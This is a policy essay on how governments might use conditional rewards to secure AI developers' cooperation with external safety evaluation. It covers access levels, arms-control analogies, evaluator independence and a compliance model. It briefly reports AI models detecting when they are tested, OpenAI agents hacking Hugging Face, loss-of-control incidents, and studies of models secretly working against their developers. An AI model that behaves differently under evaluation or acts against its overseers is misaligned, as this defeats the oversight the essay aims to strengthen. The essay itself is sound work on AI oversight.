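# Using conditional incentives to secure developer cooperation with external AI evaluation

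## External evaluation and why developers limit it

External evaluation is the testing of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by people who do not work for the developer. Most of the debate concerns a few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies control access to nearly everything an outsider would need to test the models well, including unreleased versions, training records and the staff who built them. External evaluators therefore see about as much as the developer chooses to show them. A government that wants them to see more can try to compel access by law. It can also offer the developer something in return for access, in which case it must decide what to offer and whether to provide it conditionally, in stages or outright.

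### What outside evaluators do

In the simplest evaluations, evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the main types of test in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper that Google supported. Evaluators check whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. They also look for unwanted tendencies such as deception or sabotage, attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold, and measure how much the model would help a malicious person with a realistic task. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing only the model misses too much, since a company can cause harm with a system it never releases, or have one stolen. They want evaluators to also examine a company's security, its internal use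 of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

Developers already run many such tests themselves. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind has specialist teams that try to trick its models past their safeguards. In-house testers see more of the system than any outsider does, and they can find a weakness during training, when it is still easy to fix. Brundage and colleagues still find self-testing insufficient, because a developer cannot foresee every risk of what it builds and people who work closely together tend to stop doubting one another. The developer also wants to release the product, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

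In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) credit third-party assessment with three strengths. The first is scale, since thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs. The second is diversity of background and discipline, which helps to expose blind spots. The third is independence, which they take to mean a lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. The first two strengths apply mainly to the testing of public products, because no developer will give thousands of people access to an unreleased model. The argument for external testing of unreleased models therefore rests mostly on independence. But an evaluator usually has to sign a contract with the developer to get access at all, which conflicts with this definition of independence.

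Some evidence suggests that external evaluation is worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found safety problems that developers then fixed. But the science is immature. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that results often fail to predict how a system behaves outside the test, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Even with a developer's full cooperation, evaluators can collect only imperfect evidence.

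Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred full-time dedicated safety evaluators worldwide. The UK institute is the largest body they describe, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CAISI has far less money and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Among the non-profits, METR studies how far AI systems can carry out long tasks unaided, and SecureBio tests their knowledge of dangerous biology. Private companies also do some of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic took on the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, which works inside the developer for a period.

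People disagree about whether governments or private bodies should do most of the testing. Brundage and colleagues favour private evaluators under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and they do not want one institution to be responsible for all oversight. The argument is reasonable, but several of them work for private evaluators and stand to gain from it.

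### Why access depends on consent

Anyone can query an AI product on public sale, and a few developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Evaluators need the developer's permission to test anything else, and sometimes even to test a public product. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing their account or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for such work, which would legally protect researchers who meet stated conditions.

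The law also does little to secure access for external evaluators. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law requires third-party evaluation or says how extensive it should be. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to have them evaluated, and the accompanying Code of Practice commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Signing is voluntary, however. As Brundage and colleagues explain, a developer that signs and complies is presumed to conform to the Act, which is already a reward for cooperating, and Meta and the Chinese developers had still not signed by January 2026.

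So the developer sets the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators partly support his claim. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and could choose which staff Apollo spoke to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen its arrangements over time.

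### What a developer risks by agreeing

Delay is the most visible drawback of external evaluation for developers. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen records that METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and that SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's later Astra model and got four, although at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard among evaluators. These figures don't measure delay directly, since testing can run alongside a developer's own preparations. But a developer that hopes to release a model in two weeks would have to postpone the release to wait for a four-week test.

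External evaluation also takes up developers' staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that someone has to set up secure access, negotiate terms and supervise the evaluators, and that the employees who know how to do this may be busy with other work.

Developers probably fear leaks most. Hurel and colleagues list theft of the weights, in some cases by state-sponsored attackers, among the dangers of giving outsiders access. Smaller disclosures matter too. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can work out details of its size and design, and that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An article in Lawfare explains that a company can claim research ideas,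 knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that it has achieved some capability as trade secrets. An evaluator who reports a new dangerous capability might therefore reveal a trade secret. Some developers also resist much milder disclosures. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, describes xAI's lawsuit against a California law that requires only high-level information about training data.

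It is still unclear how serious the leakage problem is. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage it with methods from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They concede that the cryptographic tools that would allow deep testing without exposing secrets are still too slow and cumbersome for large models. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company loses little by disclosing what its competitors already know. Both points are fair, but they apply least to what developers guard most closely, their weights and unpublished methods, and the most thorough tests need access to some of that material.

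Evaluators may also find something bad. Brundage and colleagues warn that press coverage of safety failures can push developers to obscure information. Findings could also be used against a developer in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents that the state's attorney general called a loss of control, and a critical outside report would be useful evidence in such a case.

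The last drawback for a developer depends on whether its rivals also take part. If one developer accepts the delay, staff time and exposure that testing involves while a rival refuses, the rival gets ahead. Brundage and colleagues worry that partial participation penalises responsible companies and leaves the public exposed to careless ones. A government can reduce this disadvantage without paying anyone by getting all the main developers to join at once.

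### What a developer gains without any reward

External evaluation can also benefit developers. Customers, especially governments and regulated industries, may trust a product more if an outsider has examined it, and insurers may offer better terms. Evaluators sometimes catch a fault before it becomes an expensive incident. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that verified good practice could reduce a company's liability when something goes wrong, and that companies will compete in a "race to the top" once the public can compare their safety practices.

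Accepting evaluators may also reduce pressure for regulation. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising, among other voluntary steps, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR noted that the accord signalled no government regulation for the time being. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four agreements two months later. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but the blogger thezvi stressed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no one was forcing it to do this. Both can be right, because a company that isn't legally required to accept evaluators may do so to avoid such a requirement.

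Charnock and colleagues argue that because companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. This inference seems too quick, since voluntary participation suggests only that developers find the current testing worthwhile, and that testing is mostly short and shallow. It is weak evidence that they would find it worthwhile to grant a month of deep access to an unreleased model, where the risk of leaks is greater and customers may notice no difference. Some developers also have hardly any customers to reassure. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise selling products. Much of the benefit of testing also goes to the public, and no one pays the developer for public safety, so an outside reward would have to make up for the missing incentive.

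### Offers, threats and how to time them

An inducement is a benefit that one party offers to change another's behaviour, and a sanction is a loss that it imposes or threatens for the same purpose. Governments commonly use both. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of California, which supports farmers who adopt sustainable pest control and fines those who break pesticide rules. The party that offers the inducement, usually a government, is called the provider.

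Suppose a town has no power to inspect restaurant kitchens but wants one owner to admit a hygiene inspector every month for a year. The owner would like to put twelve tables on the pavement, which needs the town's permission.

- **Conditional offer.** The owner gets all twelve tables once he lets the inspector in, and loses them if he later shuts her out.
- **Staged offer.** The owner gets one table after each monthly visit. This is a conditional offer in steps, and neither side ever has much at stake on the other's good faith.
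- **Unconditional offer.** The town allows all twelve tables in January whatever the owner does, hoping that he will return the favour. An unconditional gift can also make cooperation easier, as when the town pays for better lighting in the storeroom.

If the owner already had his tables and the town threatened to remove them, that would be a sanction. The line between an incentive and a sanction depends on what the owner could expect to have anyway. The same difficulty arises with AI. A developer that can now release its models freely will see a new rule requiring outside testing before release as a threat, whatever the government calls it.

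### Rewarding cooperation or rewarding a good result

In the example, the town promises the owner the tables in return for letting the inspector in. Promising them for a high hygiene score would have worse effects, because the owner would then have a reason to scrub the kitchen the night before an inspection and hide the broken freezer. If he also chose the inspector and decided whether she came back, she would have a reason to overlook the freezer.

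Cooperation here means giving evaluators the access, information, time and freedom to publish that the two sides agreed on, whether or not the model passes the test. A developer rewarded for passing could train its model on the test questions or show evaluators a favourable version, so Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on evaluation material without consent. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission for its next project has reason to soften its current report. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of products "incentivize a cordial relationship" with AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recall that, before the 2008 financial crisis, auditors who competed for contracts from the firms they audited drifted into rubber-stamping. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has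 more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The reward for cooperating with an evaluation cannot be fully separated from the consequences of its results. If a test reveals a serious danger, somebody has to act on it, and a developer that foresees a blocked release will hesitate to cooperate however generous the reward. A provider can still base the reward only on cooperation, so that a developer that gives evaluators access and then fails the test receives what it was promised. Another weakness of rewarding cooperation is that a developer may collect the reward for doing very little. Brundage and colleagues raise this objection to any broad shield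 from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which they call giving companies "something for nothing".

### Possible rewards, and the parallel with arms control

Three kinds of reward recur in the discussion. A provider can offer compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run models. It can offer a licence or legal protection, such as a limit on what a developer owes if its system causes harm despite proper precautions. Or it can permit a developer to deploy a model, or put it into use, only if the developer has let evaluators in.

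There is little direct experience of using any of these to obtain outside testing of AI, so writers turn to arms control, which also involves persuading a party to admit inspectors it would rather keep out. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control literature the idea of a trade-off between transparency and security: the information that would satisfy an inspector is often the information the inspected party most needs to protect, or is hard to separate from it. Countries that wanted treaties have had to develop special technology to get round this problem, and an AI developer worried about its weights faces a similar one. The parallel is limited because a government can legislate for a company on its own territory but not for a foreign state, and a company may want its regulator's goodwill in a way that a rival power does not. Arms control is a closer guide where the developer is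 abroad, or where the home government has no law requiring outside testing and little prospect of passing one.

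## What cooperation means and what developers have agreed to so far

A government that promises a reward for cooperation must be able to tell whether the developer cooperated. The European Code of Practice calls for "sufficient" and "appropriate" access, and a developer and an evaluator can sincerely disagree about whether the access provided meets either standard. In the restaurant example, the owner could show the inspector his dining room, keep the cold store locked and still claim the tables he was promised. To prevent this, the town would have to state in advance which rooms she may inspect and how long she may spend in them.

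### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues split evaluators' access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time to test it.

External evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model prompts and read its output, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before answering. They may also get a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide what a model can do. With grey-box access, evaluators also see some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and can fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose). White-box access lets them inspect and alter all of the model's internal activity.

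Evaluators who see only a model's answers must ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model gives a dangerous answer. With access to the underlying probabilities, they can estimate this better from fewer attempts. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting does not. On models whose weights are public, researchers with white-box access have found harmful behaviour that prompting missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such methods on a closed model.

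Information covers the model's training data, planned deployment and safeguards, and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues define minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For test results, minimal disclosure might mean only confirming that they do not contradict the outside evaluators' findings, as OpenAI did for METR in 2025. Substantial disclosure would include the developer's methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts.

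Developers can give outside evaluators anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days, although Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given more than 20. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can mostly find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

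Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Mostly minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities and the responses of safety filters | AL1 plus deployment settings and the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
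| AL3 | AL2 plus white-box access | AL2 plus detailed training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

They consider AL1 the minimum that the Code of Practice requires and AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, which have each offered most of its components at some point. By their standard, the week evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short even for AL1. The levels reflect one reading of an ambiguous Code, and companies may have granted access they never disclosed. Still, Hurel and colleagues use the same levels in their own framework, so developers and evaluators may be starting to use the same terms.

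A developer can satisfy one part of cooperation in a way that makes another useless, for example by giving evaluators documents but no time to read them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The two groups praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But if their agreement had promised only "transcripts" and two days, OpenAI could have met its terms with the incomplete set.

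### How much confidence an evaluation provides

Access levels describe what evaluators can see and do. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence others can place in an auditor's conclusions.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 they would rely even less on the company's statements, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet, for technical and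 organisational reasons.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how the company trains its models and allocates its computing power, and to interview staff. Computing records could show, for example, that a company had trained a model it did not mention. They also want every finding to come with the assumptions behind it and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A company may change its model within days of an audit, so a provider that wants up-to-date findings would have to reward continued access.

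It probably makes more sense to tie a reward to an access level than to an assurance level. A developer can decide whether to deliver documents on time, but it has much less control over how confident the evaluators end up, which also depends on their skill and the state of the science. Assurance levels are more useful to a provider deciding how much access to ask for.

### Why thorough inspection may be unacceptable

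A developer may refuse deep access even when it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse the same problem between two states, one of which could secretly build weapons while the other offers it concessions for abstaining. In their model, the first state will keep to the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal creates compared with its collapse, and therefore the most the other state can offer as a reward. The cheater loses this reward if its weapons programme succeeds, which happens with probability λ and is then visible to everyone. It also loses the reward if the programme has not yet succeeded but inspectors detect it, with probability τ. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating, which is the gain from being armed (W) rather than caught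 and punished (V), multiplied by the chance of success, minus the programme's cost (k). The factor δ gives future gains and losses less weight.

The inequality implies a minimum value of τ, the chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A larger S lowers this minimum. If the model carries over to AI, a provider that can offer and withdraw something valuable can manage with less intrusive inspection.

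Inspection also has a maximum, because inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, the inspecting state may prefer to break the deal and use the information. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could make inspection as thorough as necessary.

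Their main example of failure is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship that took years to build.

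In negotiations over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States initially proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either. The two sides later agreed on narrower ones, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a party that cites secrecy is actually worried about embarrassment.

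The conflict between transparency and security should be milder for AI developers than for hostile states. An evaluator normally doesn't want to attack the company, which worries more about who else will get the information. But the problem is worse in another way. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be hardest to accept when what is inspected is close to other secrets, and in AI the evaluator may need to see the secrets themselves. Details of a model's training can help explain both why it is dangerous and why it is better than a rival's. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

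States can also use a third party that reports only whether the inspected state has complied. This works only if both sides trust the third party, and the inspected state may have reason not to. The United States, for example, reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq. A foreign AI developer might similarly distrust an evaluator with close ties to the American government.

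### Protecting both sides' secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which the information the developer wants to keep private (P_M) overlaps with the information the evaluator needs (R_E), and the information the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E) overlaps with the information the developer needs (R_M).

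The information developers want to protect includes weights, training methods and data. Evaluators mainly want to protect their test questions and methods, because a developer that knows them can prepare for the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that detected official emissions tests and adjusted the engine's controls in response. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when tests are taking place and controls the system throughout. Developers still have a legitimate reason to monitor evaluators, who may see sensitive material or breach the agreed limits.

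Evaluators commonly test closed models through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but evaluators cannot verify that developers keep this promise. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld a separate set from it.

Evaluators might find more if they told developers about their methods. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but they would rather have developers give evaluators more information, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what developers already know. This seems right where the developer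 has a strong interest in the result, but it makes short evaluations even less productive.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss several ways to protect both parties:

- A neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each party only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
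- Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The existing proposals protect the developer and assume that it can see the entire audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving to evaluators that a developer is not recording their questions.
- A secure enclave is a sealed area of computer hardware in which a test can run without either side seeing the other's material. In an early demonstration, evaluators could run only fixed sets of questions, and the developer had to reveal the model's architecture.

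A simpler measure is for developers to give each model version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators can check whether the public received the version they tested. The identifier would not reveal how the model works.

Hurel and colleagues approach the problem from the developer's side, rating the risk of different types of access and listing ways to reduce it, based on consultations with 39 experts. They consider it riskiest to let evaluators modify a model's internals, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. They rate simple querying among the least risky, though someone could still use the answers to train an imitation of the model. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of their examples of harm do not involve evaluators. In one that does involve approved outsiders, the full weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared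 on a public file-sharing network after Meta released the model to researchers in February 2023. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this danger by keeping the weights on their own servers.

Hurel and colleagues recommend precautions such as screening evaluators' staff and imposing a contractual duty to destroy data. They also recommend logging sessions and reviewing query patterns, which could expose the test questions that Bucknall and colleagues want to protect. When Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026, there was no shared international standard for settling such conflicts.

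These methods are most promising for narrow questions, such as whether the developer released the version that evaluators tested. They are less suited to finding out why a model misbehaved, because investigators do not know in advance which records they will need. Someone has to read documents and question staff to find the cause, as an embedded evaluator would.

### What developers have granted without a formal reward

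Developers gave outsiders some access before anyone proposed embedding them. OpenAI reports that it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions and final release candidates. But developers kept control of the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may engage outsiders at the times and to the depth most likely to produce useful results. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded an arrangement under which evaluators could publish their work after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it.

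In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed later that month, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding". Reuters noted that the one-page text did not specify how companies should conduct the evaluation. A developer could therefore plausibly claim to have honoured the accord after letting an evaluator send prompts to a model for a week.

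Despite their pledges on publication, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

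Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work and established a working relationship. This exception may well apply to Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". According to one of the people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

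On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators for the first phase of its programme. The blogger Zvi quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will test whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo receives unreleased models, relevant training data, records of suspicious behaviour and contact with researchers. This appears to be more access than Charnock and colleagues found any developer giving outsiders ten months earlier.

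METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though it had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment depends on further agreement on its scope. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, which outsiders had apparently never done with a closed model, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers.

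| Term | What the companies pledged in September | What OpenAI agreed to in November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as employees | Selected models, records and staff, with no access to the company's Slack messages |
| Length | "Continued" access, according to a former OpenAI researcher | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 |
| Scope | No specific questions, as critics understood it | Agreed questions about alignment and monitoring, and none about whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments |
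| Publication | "Editorial independence" | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

Under another unusual restriction in its contract, Apollo cannot publish what it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

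OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while preserving the evaluators' independence. Three safety researchers whom the company had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and think they make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Zvi reports that the stated reason for dismissing the researchers was that they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration, so they have a personal stake in the dispute but also direct knowledge of it. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the agreements a reasonable first step but said METR's scope was extremely narrow.

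The critics are right that the November terms fall short of employee-level access. Some restrictions are easy to defend, because a company has good reason not to show every message to people who may later work with a competitor. Confidentiality explains the limited scope less well. Checking whether a company follows its own safety rules would mostly involve records of decisions, which are probably less useful to a rival than the source code and training data that OpenAI has agreed to share. Still, the agreements give evaluators more time and deeper access than before. Transluce's six weeks exceed 20 business days, which almost no evaluator had previously received.

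### Evaluators' dependence on developers

Bucknall and colleagues observe that, while evaluations are voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can walk away without consequence. This can affect what evaluators write. In their report on the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. This admission is unusually good evidence of the problem, because evaluators have every reason not to make it. It also shows that evaluators can soften a report to protect future investigations, even when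 they aren't thinking of their own income.

Evaluators can also depend on developers financially, and this can go well beyond the free use of products that METR has disclosed. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a larger financial interest in good relations with that company than one that only hopes for another contract.

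Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit, and they propose several other remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before doing certain work. An independent body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation, as a similar body does for financial auditors in the United States. The evaluators' open letter also asks for protection from retaliation.

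Disclosure is easy to require but doesn't make evaluators less dependent on developers. Waiting periods would do more, but they would keep specialists out of work in a field that has only a few hundred. The developers' proposal to stop people from working at two companies at once would protect secrets but make each evaluator more reliant on a single developer. A government could remove the financial pressure by paying evaluators itself, perhaps from a fee on all developers, but evaluators would still need the developer to give them access.

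A conditional reward could help with access, because a developer that withdrew would lose the reward. It would also give the developer a new reason to pressure whoever certifies its cooperation. The provider can reduce this pressure by basing certification on dates, logs and documents that it can inspect itself, and as little as possible on the evaluator's opinion. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement could also give evaluators so much leverage that developers have to compromise their security.

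### Terms that a provider could check

A provider can easily count the days of an evaluation, but it will find it harder to establish whether a set of documents is complete. The following terms, which roughly correspond to AL2 with the addition of interviews and rules on publication, rely on facts that both sides can record:

1. The developer supplies the version it intends to release and one without safeguards. Each has a fixed identifier, and the developer reports any later change to the release version.
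2. Evaluators can fine-tune the model and see its output probabilities and the responses of its safety filters.
3. Before testing starts, the developer delivers every document on an agreed list, including the methods and results of its own tests.
4. Evaluators have at least 20 business days, counted from the day they confirm that their access works.
5. Evaluators may ask to interview anyone who worked on the system, and the developer gives a written reason for each refusal.
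6. The developer may redact only types of information agreed in advance, and must do so by a fixed date. Evaluators mark each redaction in the published report, and the provider receives the full text.
7. Neither the evaluators' pay nor their future access depends on what they find, and a developer that ends an evaluation early explains its decision to the provider in writing.

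## When a developer gains by joining and by complying

A developer that has agreed to terms like these could still break them and collect its reward. It might leave a damaging document off the list, or give evaluators a better-behaved model than the one it plans to release. An offer therefore has to satisfy two conditions. The joining condition is that the developer does better by accepting the offer and cooperating than by staying out. The compliance condition is that, once it has accepted, the developer does better by cooperating than by concealing.

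### Deriving the conditions

Let staying out be worth zero. A developer that joins receives a reward, R. Cooperating costs it C, which covers delay, staff time and the risk of leaks. The provider may also wrongly conclude that an honest developer held something back. This happens with probability q, and the developer then loses L. Part of L may be a fine, and part may be the reward itself, if the provider can take it back. On average, joining and cooperating is worth

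R − C − qL.

A developer that joins and conceals avoids the cost C. It also makes an extra gain, G, for example from sales that follow a clean report when a full test would have exposed a fault. But the provider catches it with probability p, and it then loses L. On average, joining and concealing is worth

R + G − pL.

The joining condition requires cooperation to be worth at least as much as staying out:

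R − C − qL ≥ 0.

The compliance condition requires cooperation to be worth at least as much as concealment. R appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels, which leaves

(p − q)L ≥ C + G.

The left side is the extra loss the developer can expect from concealing rather than cooperating. The right side is everything it saves and gains by concealing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler version for companies that handle personal data, which leaves out false accusations. In that version, a company complies if the cost of complying is less than the chance of detection multiplied by the total loss if caught.

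The effect of a reward depends on when the developer can lose it. If the provider pays every developer, including those that stay out, staying out is also worth R, so the reward cancels out of the joining condition too and changes neither decision. If the provider pays developers for joining and never takes the money back, the reward encourages joining but not compliance. If a developer forfeits the reward when the provider finds a breach, the reward is part of L as well as R, so it supports both conditions.

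A gift that makes cooperation cheaper, such as a secure testing room, still helps, because it reduces C, which appears in both conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose cooperating costs a developer $20 million and concealing would gain it an extra $30 million. The provider catches half of all concealment (p = 0.5) and wrongly penalises 5% of honest developers (q = 0.05). The compliance condition becomes 0.45 × L ≥ $50 million, so L must be at least about $111 million.

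A provider could reach this figure with a forfeitable reward of 60 and a fine of 60, which make L equal to 120. The expected extra loss from concealing is then 54, against a benefit of 50. The joining condition also holds, with a margin of 60 − 20 − 6 = 34. The same reward and fine work much less well if the developer keeps the reward after a breach:

| How the provider pays the 60 | Staying out | Cooperating | Concealing |
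|---|---|---|---|
| To every developer, even those that stay out | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| To developers that join, which keep it after a breach | 0 | 37 | 60 |
| To developers that join, which forfeit it after a breach | 0 | 34 | 30 |

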